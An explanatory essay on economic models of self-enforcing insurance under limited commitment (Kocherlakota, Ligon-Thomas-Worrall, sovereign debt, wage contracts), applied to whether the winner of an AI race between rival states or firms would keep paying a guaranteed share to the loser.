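# Limited-commitment risk sharing and self-enforcing insurance between AI rivals

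## Insuring against losing the AI race when nobody can enforce the deal

AI insurance here means an agreement between rivals developing artificial intelligence (AI) that whoever gets ahead will give part of the gains to whoever falls behind. The term sometimes also refers to liability cover for damage that AI products cause, which is a separate subject. The rivals could be two states, such as the United States and China, or two companies. The leader is the party ahead at a given time, the laggard is the party behind, and the guaranteed share is the fraction of the total gains that the agreement promises the laggard. Both rivals can have good reason to sign while neither knows who will win, but once one of them is ahead, no court can make it pay.

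### What the gamble is worth

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go, gives a worked example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources against any opposition. The winner ends up with 10,000 units, the loser falls to 1, and both sides put the odds at 50:50.

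On average, the gamble pays each side about 5,000 units. A party that cared only about averages would see little difference between racing and a sure 5,000, and would have nothing to insure. Forethought assumes that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls. In its example, utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for someone, equals the base-10 logarithm of resources. Going from 1 unit to 10 therefore adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A sure 100 units, or 10², has the same utility.

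Those 100 units are the gamble's certainty equivalent, which Autor (2016), in *Uncertainty, Risk Preference, and Expected Utility Theory*, defines as the amount someone would accept for certain in place of the gamble. A party is risk-averse if it prefers a gamble's average payoff for certain to the gamble itself, so its certainty equivalent is below the average. Autor's example is a coin flip that wins $10 million on heads and loses $9.8 million on tails. It pays $100,000 on average, but many people would refuse it. He also points out that people with identical preferences and resources can still gain from trading risk. This applies to the two rivals, who differ only in which of them will turn out to be lucky.

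Each side would therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the race. Guaranteeing both sides 100 units takes 200 of the 10,000 and leaves a surplus of 9,800 for them to divide as they like. An even split gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times what the gamble was worth to it. Any fixed split between 1:99 and 99:1 is better for both than racing.

The surplus shrinks as the odds become more uneven. If one side wins with probability p, its certainty equivalent is 10 to the power 4p, and its rival's is 10 to the power 4(1 − p). The surpluses in the table below come from Forethought, and the minimum demands are illustrations calculated with its formula.

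| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the underdog accepts | Surplus | Surplus as % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Some deal exists at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes very lopsided as the odds do. Once the favourite's chance of winning passes about 92%, it would rather race than split evenly. At odds of 99:1, the favourite wants at least 91% of everything, while the underdog would settle for about 0.01%.

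Forethought concludes from this that waiting to make a deal reduces the expected surplus. If both sides form their beliefs sensibly, today's odds are their best guess of tomorrow's. The odds will still move, and a move away from 50:50 destroys more surplus than an equal move towards it creates. For example, if news will soon make one side or the other a 90% favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side the news favours. The favourite may have some reason to hold out, since waiting improves its bargaining position, but the underdog can persuade it to deal now by offering it a larger share of the surplus that waiting would destroy.

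The size of the surplus depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If both sides instead have utility equal to the square root of resources, which makes them less risk-averse, and everything else stays the same, the gamble is worth about 2,550 units to each and the surplus drops from 98% of the total to about 49%. Forethought's own example is milder. Two parties with square-root utility face an even chance of 100 units or 25, and pooling raises each one's expected utility from 7.5 to 7.91. It is hard to know what utility function a great power has, so we can be much more confident that two risk-averse rivals who face opposite risks gain something by sharing them than we can be about how much they gain.

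### Why the winner would stop paying

Suppose the two countries agreed on 5,000 units each, and the United States has now won the race. As an illustration on Forethought's scale, honouring the deal gives it a utility of about 3.7, and keeping everything gives it 4. The difference is small because utility is logarithmic, which makes losing terrible but also means that a second 5,000 units adds little utility. But the United States would get nothing in return for giving up those units, since it has already won and no longer needs insurance. Its rival, left with 1 unit, cannot enforce the deal.

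Forethought recognises that great powers have no stronger authority to appeal to, and that the usual reasons for keeping a treaty, such as reputation and the fear of sanctions, no longer restrain a state that can gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking it. A reader commenting on the short version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, points out that history has many examples of stronger parties dishonouring their earlier deals. Forethought suggests several remedies, from mutual deterrence to jointly built AI enforcers. It is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

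A deal like this can be judged by whether it is attractive beforehand and whether it is fair. It is plainly attractive beforehand to risk-averse rivals with near-even odds of winning. On fairness, Forethought compares early deals to choices behind a "veil of ignorance", the device that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used to ask what social arrangements people would choose without knowing their own place in them. Rivals who can't tell which of them will need help have some reason to write terms that are good for both, whereas rivals who already know will bargain based on their relative strength. The veil is only partial, since each side knows a lot about its own chances.

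Or they may be asking whether the winner will keep the deal, which neither of the other answers settles. An even split can be attractive and fair when it is signed, but it becomes worthless after the race ends if the winner won't honor it. The winner might keep a promise of a few percent, even though it looks stingy.

Such a promise would also be worth having. A fixed split like Forethought's is full insurance, meaning that neither party's share depends on who wins. A guaranteed share of less than half leaves some of the risk in place. Under Forethought's assumptions of log utility and even odds, if the winner hands over just 1% of the 10,000 units, the loser has 100 units instead of 1. Before the race, the prospect is then worth about 995 certain units to each side instead of 100. It is worth about 2,180 if the winner hands over 5%, and 5,000 if it hands over 50%. A 1% promise that the winner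 keeps therefore improves both sides' prospects far more than a 50% promise that it breaks. Before they sign anything, the rivals need to know the largest share that a winner would actually keep handing over.

### Promises without courts

Economists have studied promises of this kind since the early 1980s. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) modelled a firm that shields a worker from swings in the market wage when either can walk away at no cost. Other economists looked at poor villages, where a household with a good harvest helps one with a bad harvest without a written agreement. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) credit Posner with suggesting in 1980 that such schemes could last without outside enforcement, and Kimball with establishing this in 1988. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without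 Commitment*, worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households could keep up. Sovereign debt is the closest parallel to the AI case because, as Aguiar and Amador (2013) stress in *Sovereign Debt*, governments don't answer to a legal authority in the way that companies do. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) asked why a government would repay foreign banks that can do little to collect.

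All of these models start from limited commitment, the assumption that no party can bind itself to future payments and any party may leave at any time. An agreement that survives under that assumption is self-enforcing: every party prefers to keep it at every date and in every state of the world, with no outside enforcer. (The condition for each party, that keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as leaving it, is the participation constraint.)

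Repeated dealings can enforce an agreement without a court, because each party can respond to what the other did before. Eaton and Gersovitz give the example of a country that borrows when its crops fail and repays after a good harvest. Repaying is painful and lenders have no good way to force it, but the country pays so that it can borrow again if its crops fail. Lenders can therefore safely lend up to the amount at which the gain from defaulting equals the cost of losing access to credit. When incomes swing predictably between good and bad years, this limit is higher for countries with bigger swings because they need credit more. Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, treat the relationship as a kind of barter over time, in which the surplus both sides expect from continuing is enough reason to cooperate.

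Future benefits have to outweigh a present sacrifice, so it matters how much a party cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, β, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply benefits once for each period of delay. A benefit of 1 in every future period is worth 9 today to a party with a β of 0.9, but only 1 to a party with a β of 0.5, so the more patient party would sacrifice up to nine times as much to keep the same benefits coming. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that if the parties are patient enough, the best arrangement without commitment reaches full sharing in the long run, and that otherwise it always falls short. Ligon and colleagues note that β can also account for the chance that the relationship ends, which lowers it.

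Threats must also be believable. In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own plan while the others stick to theirs. But a plan can still contain a bluff, which is a threat the party would never want to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out bluffs by requiring each party's plan to be its best choice from every point onwards, including the points that arise only after somebody has broken the deal. "If you cheat, I will never share with you again" is believable, because once both sides expect nothing from each other, giving nothing is the best either can do. Economists call this outcome, in which each party goes it alone and shares nothing from then on, autarky. Ligon and colleagues point out that a permanent return to autarky is the harshest punishment that is believable in this sense. If the fear of autarky can't hold an agreement together, no other believable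 threat within the relationship can, and only a penalty from outside it would help.

Repeated interaction doesn't make threats credible if everybody knows when it will end. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* illustrates this with a chain store that faces a new competitor in one market after another and wants to scare off later competitors by fighting the early ones. In the last market, the store has no later competitor to scare, so it won't fight. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the second-to-last market wouldn't scare anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

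Forethought's example is starker, since the race happens once and the winner's advantage is permanent. Eaton and Gersovitz describe an equivalent borrower, a government that plans to borrow for a while and then never again. It will repudiate its debts as soon as it has to pay back more than it receives, so lenders who understand this won't lend to it at all. They add that fast-growing countries may have less incentive to repay because they don't expect to need the credit market again. A leader that can never lose its lead is in the same position, and without an outside penalty it wouldn't honour any guaranteed share. A leader that might still fall behind is more like the farming country after a good harvest, and can have a selfish reason to pay.

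## When the lucky party keeps paying

When a party is ahead today but could be behind tomorrow, how much it will hand over depends on how much it values the help it may need later. The standard model of this choice, from Narayana Kocherlakota's *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), has two parties that live forever. In every period, chance splits one unit of a perishable good between them, so if one party gets a share y, the other gets 1 − y. Each split is independent of the earlier ones, and neither party is luckier than the other on average. Both see the split, and each can then give some of its share to the other, but neither can bind itself to give anything in the future.

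The parties have the same discount factor β and the same utility function u. Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, so both are risk-averse. Since the total never changes, the only risk is in how it is divided, and full insurance would remove that risk by giving each party a constant share in every period. Both parties are selfish, so a lucky party gives something away only because it is certain to be unlucky later.

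### What holds the agreement together

The threat to stop sharing forever is the harshest believable threat in this model, because no self-enforcing agreement can give a party less than it would get by going it alone. Any party can refuse to pay, now and in every later period, and still consume at least its own share each time.

This makes it fairly easy to check whether an agreement can last. We can assume that any breach ends the sharing for good, and ask whether either party would ever prefer that. Take a party that has just drawn a share y and would consume c this period if it kept the agreement. Its participation constraint is:

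u(c) + β × (value of staying) ≥ u(y) + β × V_aut

The left side is the value of keeping the agreement, which is the utility of what the party consumes now plus the discounted value of what it expects from the agreement from the next period on. The right side is the value of leaving, which is the utility of keeping its whole share now plus the discounted value of being on its own afterward, V_aut. A direct penalty for breach would be subtracted from the right side, but Kocherlakota's model has none. An unlucky party that is receiving help has no reason to leave, but a lucky party has to give up u(y) − u(c) today and will do so only if the future insurance is worth at least that much.

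The constraint has to hold for both parties in every period, but for full insurance we only need to check the most tempting moment, when a party has just drawn the largest possible share, y_max. An even split gives each party a utility of u(1/2) in every period forever, which is worth u(1/2)/(1 − β). So the even split enforces itself if:

u(1/2)/(1 − β) ≥ u(y_max) + βV_aut

If this condition fails, no other fixed split works either. Any uneven split gives one party less than half, and that party has even more reason to leave when it is lucky.

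### A worked example

Kocherlakota gives an example in which full insurance fails. Utility is the square root of consumption, β is 0.5, and a fair coin toss each period gives one party everything and the other nothing. A party on its own has a utility of 1 when it is lucky and 0 when it isn't, which averages 0.5. With a β of 0.5, a constant stream of utility is worth twice its amount per period, so V_aut, the value of being on its own, is 1. A lucky party that keeps everything and leaves therefore gets 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Sharing equally forever would give it √0.5, or about 0.707, each period, which is worth only 1.414, so it leaves.

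In this example, the largest transfer that would survive is 36% every time. The lucky party then keeps 0.64 and has a utility of √0.64 = 0.8 now. In each later period it has an even chance of being lucky, with a utility of 0.8, or unlucky, with a utility of √0.36 = 0.6. That averages 0.7 per period, and the whole future stream is also worth 0.7 today. By paying, the lucky party gets 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, exactly what it would get by leaving, so it would leave if it had to hand over any more each time.

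The table below extends this example to other transfers. Its last column compares the parties' prospects before a coin toss with what full insurance would give them.

| Transfer by the lucky party | Its payoff from paying | Its payoff from leaving | Share of the full-insurance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.581 | 1.500 | 64% |
| 25% | 1.549 | 1.500 | 88% |
| 36% | 1.500 | 1.500 | 97% |
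| 50% | 1.414 | 1.500 | 100% |

The parties lose very little here by not splitting the prize evenly. A 36% transfer gives them 97% of the benefit of full insurance, because the first few percent matter most to someone who would otherwise have nothing. Even when the lucky party holds the whole prize, its preferred transfer is 10% rather than zero, because in return the other side promises to do the same when their positions are reversed.

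The participation constraint shows which agreements could last, but not which one the parties will choose. Every transfer from 0% to 36% is self-enforcing in this example. Kocherlakota says he does not try to explain how parties would reach the best agreement. Two parties who expect nothing from each other will share nothing, even though both could do much better.

### Patience, risk aversion and bigger swings

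Full insurance becomes easier to sustain if the parties are more patient, more risk-averse or exposed to more risk. Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, derived a formula for the smallest discount factor at which an even split enforces itself. When the total is constant, it comes to:

smallest β = cost ÷ (cost + gain)

By sharing, the luckiest party loses u(y_max) − u(1/2) in utility today. The gain is the amount insurance adds to a party's average utility in each later period. In Kocherlakota's example, the loss is 0.293 and the gain is 0.207, so the parties would need a β of at least 0.586, but their β is only 0.5.

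The figures below are illustrations calculated with Laczó's formula. Fourth-root utility represents parties that are more risk-averse than those with square-root utility.

| Utility | How chance splits the total | Smallest β for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | Two thirds to one party and one third to the other | 0.91 |
| Square root | Evenly in half of all periods, all or nothing in the rest | 0.74 |
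| Square root | All or nothing in every period | 0.59 |
| Fourth root | All or nothing in every period | 0.32 |

Risk aversion helps because it makes insurance more valuable relative to a windfall. The effect of risk is less obvious, since a bigger prize also makes leaving more tempting. Kocherlakota avoids this by making the draws riskier without changing the largest possible share, as in the move from the second row of the table to the third, so the temptation to leave stays the same while going it alone becomes worse.

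When the prize grows, as it does between the first row and the third, the lucky party gives up almost three times as much by sharing, but the gain from insurance becomes about twenty times as large. The agreement is therefore easier to keep. Laczó proved that more risk makes agreements easier to keep whenever the total is constant and there are at most three possible incomes. She also found that more risk doesn't always help if the total is uncertain too, because sharing can't protect the parties from a fall in the total. That is a reason for caution in applying the result to AI, where the size of the gains could depend on who wins and how.

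Sometimes the parties can't share anything. *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection* (Saunders 2007) gives an example in which two parties with logarithmic utility take turns receiving two thirds and one third of the total. No sharing is self-enforcing unless β is above 0.5. Above that, they can share partially, until β reaches about 0.71 and an even split becomes self-enforcing. At a β of 0.6, for example, the party receiving two thirds consumes 58.2% of the total instead of 66.7%. In Kocherlakota's all-or-nothing example, some small transfer is self-enforcing at any positive β, because a party with nothing gains so much from receiving even a little.

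### What happens in the long run

The parties might do better with an agreement whose terms change as events unfold than with one that fixes the same split forever. A self-enforcing agreement is constrained-efficient if no other self-enforcing agreement makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Kocherlakota found that where such agreements end up depends on whether the parties could sustain at least one full-insurance split.

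If the parties are patient enough for some fixed split to be self-enforcing, every constrained-efficient agreement eventually becomes a fixed split. In the square-root example with a β of 0.9, a party that always consumes a share c will stay if √c is at least 0.55, so any fixed split that gives each party at least about 30% is self-enforcing. If the parties start with a more lopsided deal, the party with the worse terms will threaten to leave when it is lucky, and the other will have to improve those terms until the split reaches about 30:70. From then on, luck doesn't affect what either of them consumes. "In the long run, the lack of commitment is irrelevant," Kocherlakota writes, although it still limits how unequal the final split can be. Even very patient parties can't sustain every fixed split that both would prefer to going it alone.

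If no full-insurance split is self-enforcing, the parties stay partly insured forever. Even so, when chance splits the total fairly evenly, neither party is tempted to leave, and small differences in luck may not affect consumption at all. When one party draws a share large enough to tempt it to leave, the other has to let it consume more, and the larger its share, the more it consumes. Kocherlakota confirmed this divide between patient and impatient parties in the 1996 article.

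Kocherlakota had concluded that parties with only partial insurance would go on treating each other differently depending on who had been lucky in the past. Koeppl (2004), in *Differentiability of the Efficient Frontier when Commitment to Risk Sharing is Limited*, showed that this conclusion relied on the curve of best trade-offs between the two parties' utilities having no kinks, which isn't always true. When there are two equally likely outcomes, as in a coin toss, and full insurance isn't possible, the curve has a kink at the point where the parties are equally well off. The best agreement then settles down to the same transfer every time, regardless of who was lucky before.

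Koeppl's result applies to the 36% example. Whatever terms the parties start with, a constrained-efficient agreement moves to the 36% transfer once the party with the worse terms has been lucky, and it stays there. With other patterns of luck, transfers that depend on history can do better than fixed ones. Insurance remains partial even with Koeppl's correction.

Insurance stays partial in this model only because neither party can commit. Kocherlakota points out that if one of them could, full insurance would always be possible, provided the other gets a large enough share. In the square-root example with a β of 0.5, a party that is free to leave would accept a constant 56.25% of the total, since a utility of √0.5625 = 0.75 per period has a discounted value of exactly 1.5. The party that can commit would get the other 43.75%, which by this illustrative calculation gives it a utility of about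 0.66 per period, against an average of 0.5 on its own. So a party could gain from binding itself even if its rival can't do the same.

### If the relationship can end

The parties don't have to live forever, since β can include the chance that the relationship ends. In the illustrative 36% example, a one-in-ten chance each period that sharing will end lowers the effective β from 0.5 to 0.45 and the largest self-enforcing transfer to about 29%. The participation constraint and the full-insurance condition keep the same form, but the parties have less future sharing to lose.

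The parties may also change over time. *Intergenerational Insurance* (2024) studies a society in which transfers go only from the young to the old. Each generation takes part only briefly, but the young must still find it worthwhile to join. The leaders of a government or a company could similarly keep an agreement whose benefits will come after they leave, if they care about their successors.

A known end date does much more damage, because the agreement then unravels from the last period back, like the chain store's threats. Ligon and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen if breach also carries a direct penalty, because a lucky party then has something to lose even in the last period. They conjecture that, with such a penalty, their results would hold approximately if the end were far enough away.

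### If the parties can hide their luck

In Kocherlakota's model, a party can't hide a windfall. The two parties' incomes always add up to one unit, so each can work out the other's by subtracting its own. If the total is uncertain, a lucky party can also avoid paying by claiming that it was unlucky.

Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, compared the two problems using a model in which a customer with an uncertain income deals with an insurer that always keeps its word. When the insurer can see the customer's income, full insurance is possible under essentially the same condition as Kocherlakota's, with average income in place of half the total. When the insurer can't see it, full insurance is impossible however patient the customer is. Full insurance would give a truthful customer the same consumption in good and bad periods, so the customer could always report a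 bad period and keep the payout.

Karaivanov also proved that it is harder to stop a customer from lying about its income than to stop it from leaving. A customer that refuses a payment and leaves keeps its income but loses its insurance. If it instead stays and pretends to be poor, it keeps its income, may receive a payout, and has a future in the agreement that is at least as good as going it alone. Any agreement that makes lying unattractive therefore makes leaving unattractive too.

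Hidden income can make a large practical difference. In Karaivanov's simulation, the customer has a β of 0.95 and earns either 1 or 2 with equal odds. Its consumption hardly changes with its income if the only problem is that it might leave. If it can also hide its income, the agreement does only somewhat better than letting it save on its own. AI rivals can conceal what their systems can do, so a leader might avoid paying without openly breaking the agreement. A visible winner would therefore keep making a transfer like the 36% in the example, but the participation constraint alone can't guarantee that a winner that hides its lead would pay.

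### If exclusion doesn't last

One missed payment may not realistically end all cooperation forever, so Ligon and colleagues also consider parties that eventually start sharing again. This makes leaving more attractive, so the agreement can't require the lucky party to share as much, but the general pattern of the best agreement stays the same. The loss from leaving can still be substantial. Suppose that in the 36% example a lucky party keeps everything, stops sharing for a while, and then returns to the agreement on its old terms.

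| Further periods without sharing | Largest self-enforcing transfer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 31% |
| Forever | 36% |

Three periods of exclusion work almost as well as permanent exclusion because these parties are very impatient. More patient parties would care more about what happens after the third period.

A punishment can also be permanent but mild. Saunders returns to the two parties who take turns receiving two thirds of the total, now with a β of 0.75. If any breach ends all sharing, they can sustain an even split. If they would instead keep sharing a little after a breach, so that the richer party consumes about 64% rather than 67%, the best agreement they can sustain gives the richer party 55%. The poorer party then gets 45%, a tenth less than under an even split.

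Saunders also shows that we can predict little without knowing the punishment. If the parties waste nothing and neither would ever do better alone, then, subject to a technical condition, almost any pattern of sharing can be the best possible one under some believable punishment. So if we see two parties share only a little, we can't tell whether they are impatient or bad at punishing each other.

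Another objection is that ending all cooperation after a breach hurts the innocent party too. Both sides would gain from starting again, and a party that expects this has less to fear. Kocherlakota thought that allowing such renegotiation would weaken the threat and reduce how much cooperation the parties could sustain. Ligon and colleagues argue that it need not. The innocent party can take the guilty one back on terms that leave the guilty party no better off than it would be alone, and keep the rest of the benefit. The guilty party suffers as much as it would from permanent exclusion, but the innocent party gains from the punishment and has no reason to call it off. This seems a good answer, though it requires the innocent party to be able to hold out for those terms.

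A party might also have a better option after a breach, such as another partner. Kocherlakota expected that less sharing would be possible in that case but that the long-run pattern would be the same, provided that the value of leaving doesn't depend on what the party did earlier. He was less sure what would happen if parties could save, since a party could then prepare for its own exit. Ligon and colleagues cite a stronger result by the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff. If a party can put its money into an account that earns a normal return and pays out when the party is unlucky, no risk-sharing agreement can last without a direct penalty for breach, because the party would take its winnings and insure itself.

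### If the winner expects to keep winning

Kocherlakota assumes that draws are independent over time, so today's winner is as likely as today's loser to need help tomorrow. Ligon and colleagues allow luck to persist, as long as each state of the world can still give way to any other. The participation constraint works the same way, except that the value of going it alone now depends on who is currently ahead. In the long run, the parties still reach full insurance if they can sustain any full-insurance split, and otherwise they still settle into a pattern of partial insurance that doesn't depend on their starting terms. But a party that will probably stay ahead has less use for insurance, so it generally transfers less when its lead is more durable.

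The extreme case is a lead that can never be lost. In the square-root example, a permanent winner that keeps everything has a utility of 1 in every period, which is worth 2 in total. Handing over just 1% each period would reduce the total to about 1.99, so the winner wouldn't hand over even that much.

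## How the best self-enforcing agreement changes over time

The transfer in Kocherlakota's coin-toss example is always 36%, but when luck can take more than two forms, what a party gets today under the best self-enforcing agreement usually depends partly on who was lucky earlier. Ligon and colleagues found a short rule that describes how this works for any two parties. The rule grew out of an earlier model of wages, where it is easier to follow because only one number changes.

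### The wage contract

In the 1988 model by Thomas and Worrall, a worker can sell labour each period at the spot wage, the market rate, which varies randomly. The worker is risk-averse and can't save or borrow. The firm cares only about its average profit, so it could insure the worker by always paying the same wage. But the worker would then want to quit whenever the spot wage was high, and the firm would want to hire someone cheaper whenever it was low. There is no immediate penalty for leaving, but whoever leaves has to trade at the spot wage from then on. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, justify this by assuming that everyone sees who broke the contract and nobody will sign another one with them.

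The best contract sets a fixed range of contract wages for each spot wage. If last period's contract wage is within the range for today's spot wage, the worker keeps it. Otherwise the contract wage moves to the nearest end of the range.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the range is 80 to 95 when the spot wage is 80, 90 to 110 when it is 100, and 105 to 120 when it is 120. A worker paid 100 drops to 95 if the spot wage falls to 80. When the spot wage recovers to 100, the worker stays at 95, which is within the new range. If the spot wage then rises to 120, the worker moves up to 105 and stays there when the spot wage returns to 100. The contract wage varies less than the spot wage and tends to stay near its previous level.

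Thomas and Worrall's later survey gives a simple argument for changing the wage only when somebody would otherwise leave. Suppose the wage is set to fall from 100 to 90 next period, even though the firm would stay if it had to pay slightly more than 90. The firm could instead pay slightly less now and slightly more next period. A risk-averse worker prefers the steadier wage, so the firm can keep the worker equally satisfied at a lower average cost. The worker also has less reason to quit next period, and the firm still has no reason to leave. The original contract therefore wasn't the best one. In the best contract, the wage falls only if the firm would otherwise leave, and by the same reasoning it rises only if the worker would otherwise quit.

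### Two parties who both want insurance

When both parties are risk-averse, Ligon and colleagues track a ratio of marginal utilities instead of a wage. A party's marginal utility is the extra utility it would get from one more unit of consumption, which is higher when the party consumes less. The ratio, λ, is party B's marginal utility divided by party A's, so it rises when A consumes more relative to B. With logarithmic utility, λ equals A's consumption divided by B's, so A gets half of the total when λ is 1 and two thirds when λ is 2.

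Under full insurance, λ never changes. If it did, A would value an extra unit more highly relative to B in some periods than in others, and both could gain by trading consumption between those periods. Without commitment, a constant λ may be impossible, because a party with a very good draw might leave. Each state of the world, meaning each combination of incomes, therefore has its own range of permitted ratios:

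- If last period's λ is inside today's range, the parties keep it.
- If last period's λ is below today's range, they raise it to the bottom of the range.
- If last period's λ is above today's range, they lower it to the top of the range.

Apart from this, the parties only choose a starting ratio, which determines how they divide the gains from the agreement at the outset. *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments* (Foss, Shneer and colleagues, 2014) states the same rule in terms of consumption for Kocherlakota's setting, where the total is constant. Each state has a range of possible shares for A, and A's share changes only when it would otherwise fall outside the current state's range.

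At the bottom of a range, A is indifferent between staying and leaving. It has just drawn an income that makes leaving attractive, and the old ratio wouldn't give it enough to stay. B gives A just enough to keep it in the agreement, because giving more would move λ further from its old value than necessary and the parties would lose some insurance. At the top of the range, B is indifferent instead.

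When the terms must change to keep A from leaving, the new terms don't depend on how much A gave or received before. What A could get by leaving depends only on today's state, which determines both its current income and its chances of being lucky later. The agreement has to give A exactly that much utility, and there is only one best way to do so. (If there were two, the parties could average them and, because they are risk-averse, would be better off.) But as long as λ stays inside the range for each new state, the parties keep the terms they last set, possibly many periods ago.

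Ligon and colleagues stress that the ends of the ranges are the best choices, not the limits of what is possible. B could sometimes persuade A to accept less today by promising it more later. That would keep today's ratio closer to yesterday's, but it would make future consumption more uneven and worsen risk sharing overall. A party that gets "just enough to stay" gets just enough over the whole future of the agreement, and it may get more today than the minimum that could have kept it in.

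If all the ranges have at least one ratio in common, the parties can settle permanently on such a ratio, which gives them full insurance. If the ranges have none in common, the ratio keeps changing forever.

### Two households and a loan

Ligon and colleagues apply the rule to two households with logarithmic utility. In each period, each household earns 1 unit but has a 10% chance of losing half of it. The two risks are independent, so in 81% of periods neither household has a loss, in 18% only one does, and in 1% both do. When only one household has a loss, an even split would require the other to hand over 0.25, leaving each with 0.75.

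| Discount factor β | What the households can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.855 | No insurance |
| 0.855 to 0.965 | Partial insurance |
| Above 0.965 | Full insurance eventually |

These households must be much more patient than the parties in the coin-toss example, where an even split requires a β of only 0.586. A household that helps today has a 9% chance of needing help in each later period, and even then it will still have half its income. Because its losses would be rare and moderate, the promise of future insurance gives it less reason to help now.

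The partial insurance looks like a loan. These illustrative figures are calculated from the model with a β of 0.95. Suppose household A has a loss and household B doesn't. B gives A 0.235, slightly less than an even split would require, so A consumes 49% of their combined income and B 51%. They then keep that 49:51 split. In normal periods, when each earns 1, A consumes 0.98 and B 1.02, as if A were repaying B 0.02 per period. If both households have a loss, the repayment for that period halves to 0.01.

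The rest of the arrangement differs from a bank loan because repayments in normal periods depend only on which household had the most recent loss. If A has another loss while it is still repaying, B gives it another 0.235, and A's later repayments don't increase. If B has a loss instead, A gives B 0.235 and A's old debt is cancelled. B then pays A 0.02 in each normal period until A has another loss.

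The promise of repayment makes the first household more willing to help, which allows the transfer to be so large. An ordinary loan would have the same advantage, but it could also discourage a household already in debt from helping, as Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997) explain in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*. Suppose A still owes B a large debt when B needs help. If the households kept a running account, A's help would only reduce its debt, and A couldn't look forward to any repayments. A might prefer to refuse and leave the debt unpaid. Cancelling the old debt gives A a reason to help, because it can then expect to be repaid.

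If households are less patient, with a β of 0.92 for example, B hands over only 0.171, and A then pays back about 0.026 in each normal period. A is now indifferent between repaying and leaving even when nobody has had a loss, so B can't ask for more.

### What memory adds

Coate and Ravallion studied agreements between two households in which transfers depend only on current incomes, so a household that receives a transfer does not have to repay it later. In terms of the rule above, λ returns to its starting value whenever that value is in today's range, instead of staying where it was last period.

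Such a scheme is simple, and nobody has to remember who helped last, but it can be much worse than the best self-enforcing agreement. For the two households in the example, the 1997 paper compares the best history-free gift, the best self-enforcing agreement and a simple loan. The borrower repays the loan in the next period unless it has to help the lender then, in which case the lender forgives the debt. The table shows how much of the gain from full insurance each achieves.

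| β | Gift that ignores history | Loan with forgiveness | Best self-enforcing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.93 | 43% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.92 | 9% | 65% | 89% |
| 0.91 | 0% | 47% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 25% | 66% |
| 0.89 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

At a β of 0.92, the lucky household will give only about 0.01 but will lend about 0.105, even though it expects to get back only 0.038. Under the best agreement, it gives 0.171. Without forgiveness, the simple loan does no better than a gift in this example.

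Memory helps most when the parties are impatient. At a β of 0.95, gifts achieve most of what is possible. Below about 0.92 they achieve nothing, but the best agreement still achieves a lot. The benefit also depends on the pattern of luck. In the coin-toss example, memory adds nothing in the long run, because someone wins everything in every period and there are no normal periods in which a party could repay.

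### When the unluckier party pays

With more than two possible incomes, the poorer party can end up paying the richer one, because the repayment it owes for earlier help can exceed the insurance payment it is due. The economists Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull had found this pattern in simulations, and Ligon and colleagues explain it.

Suppose each party can earn 3, 2 or 1, with ranges invented for illustration. When A earns 3 and B earns 1, A would have 75% of the total on its own, and the range for its share is 73% to 75%. A had a worse draw in the previous period, so its share rises to 73%. In the next period, A earns 2 and B earns 1 again. The range for A's share is now 65% to 68%, so its share falls to 68%. But 68% of the total of 3 is 2.04, and A earned only 2. B therefore has to give A 0.04, even though B has half of A's income. Under full insurance on equal terms, A would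 have given B 0.5.

B is repaying A for its help in the previous period. This must happen if the ranges for the two states don't overlap, and Ligon and colleagues show that there is always some level of patience, just above the minimum needed for any sharing, at which the ranges don't overlap. Between AI rivals, the same logic could require a laggard to pay a leader whose lead had just narrowed. That might be efficient, but the laggard's government would struggle to explain it to the public.

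### When only one side can leave

Sometimes only one party can bind itself, as when a firm can't go back on a wage promise but its workers can quit. Each range then has a lower limit but no upper limit, because the firm never has to be persuaded to stay. The worker's wage never falls, and it rises only when a better outside opportunity would otherwise make the worker quit, by just enough to prevent that. In their survey, Thomas and Worrall trace this result to Bengt Holmström's two-period model from 1983, which Paul Beaudry and John DiNardo extended in 1991.

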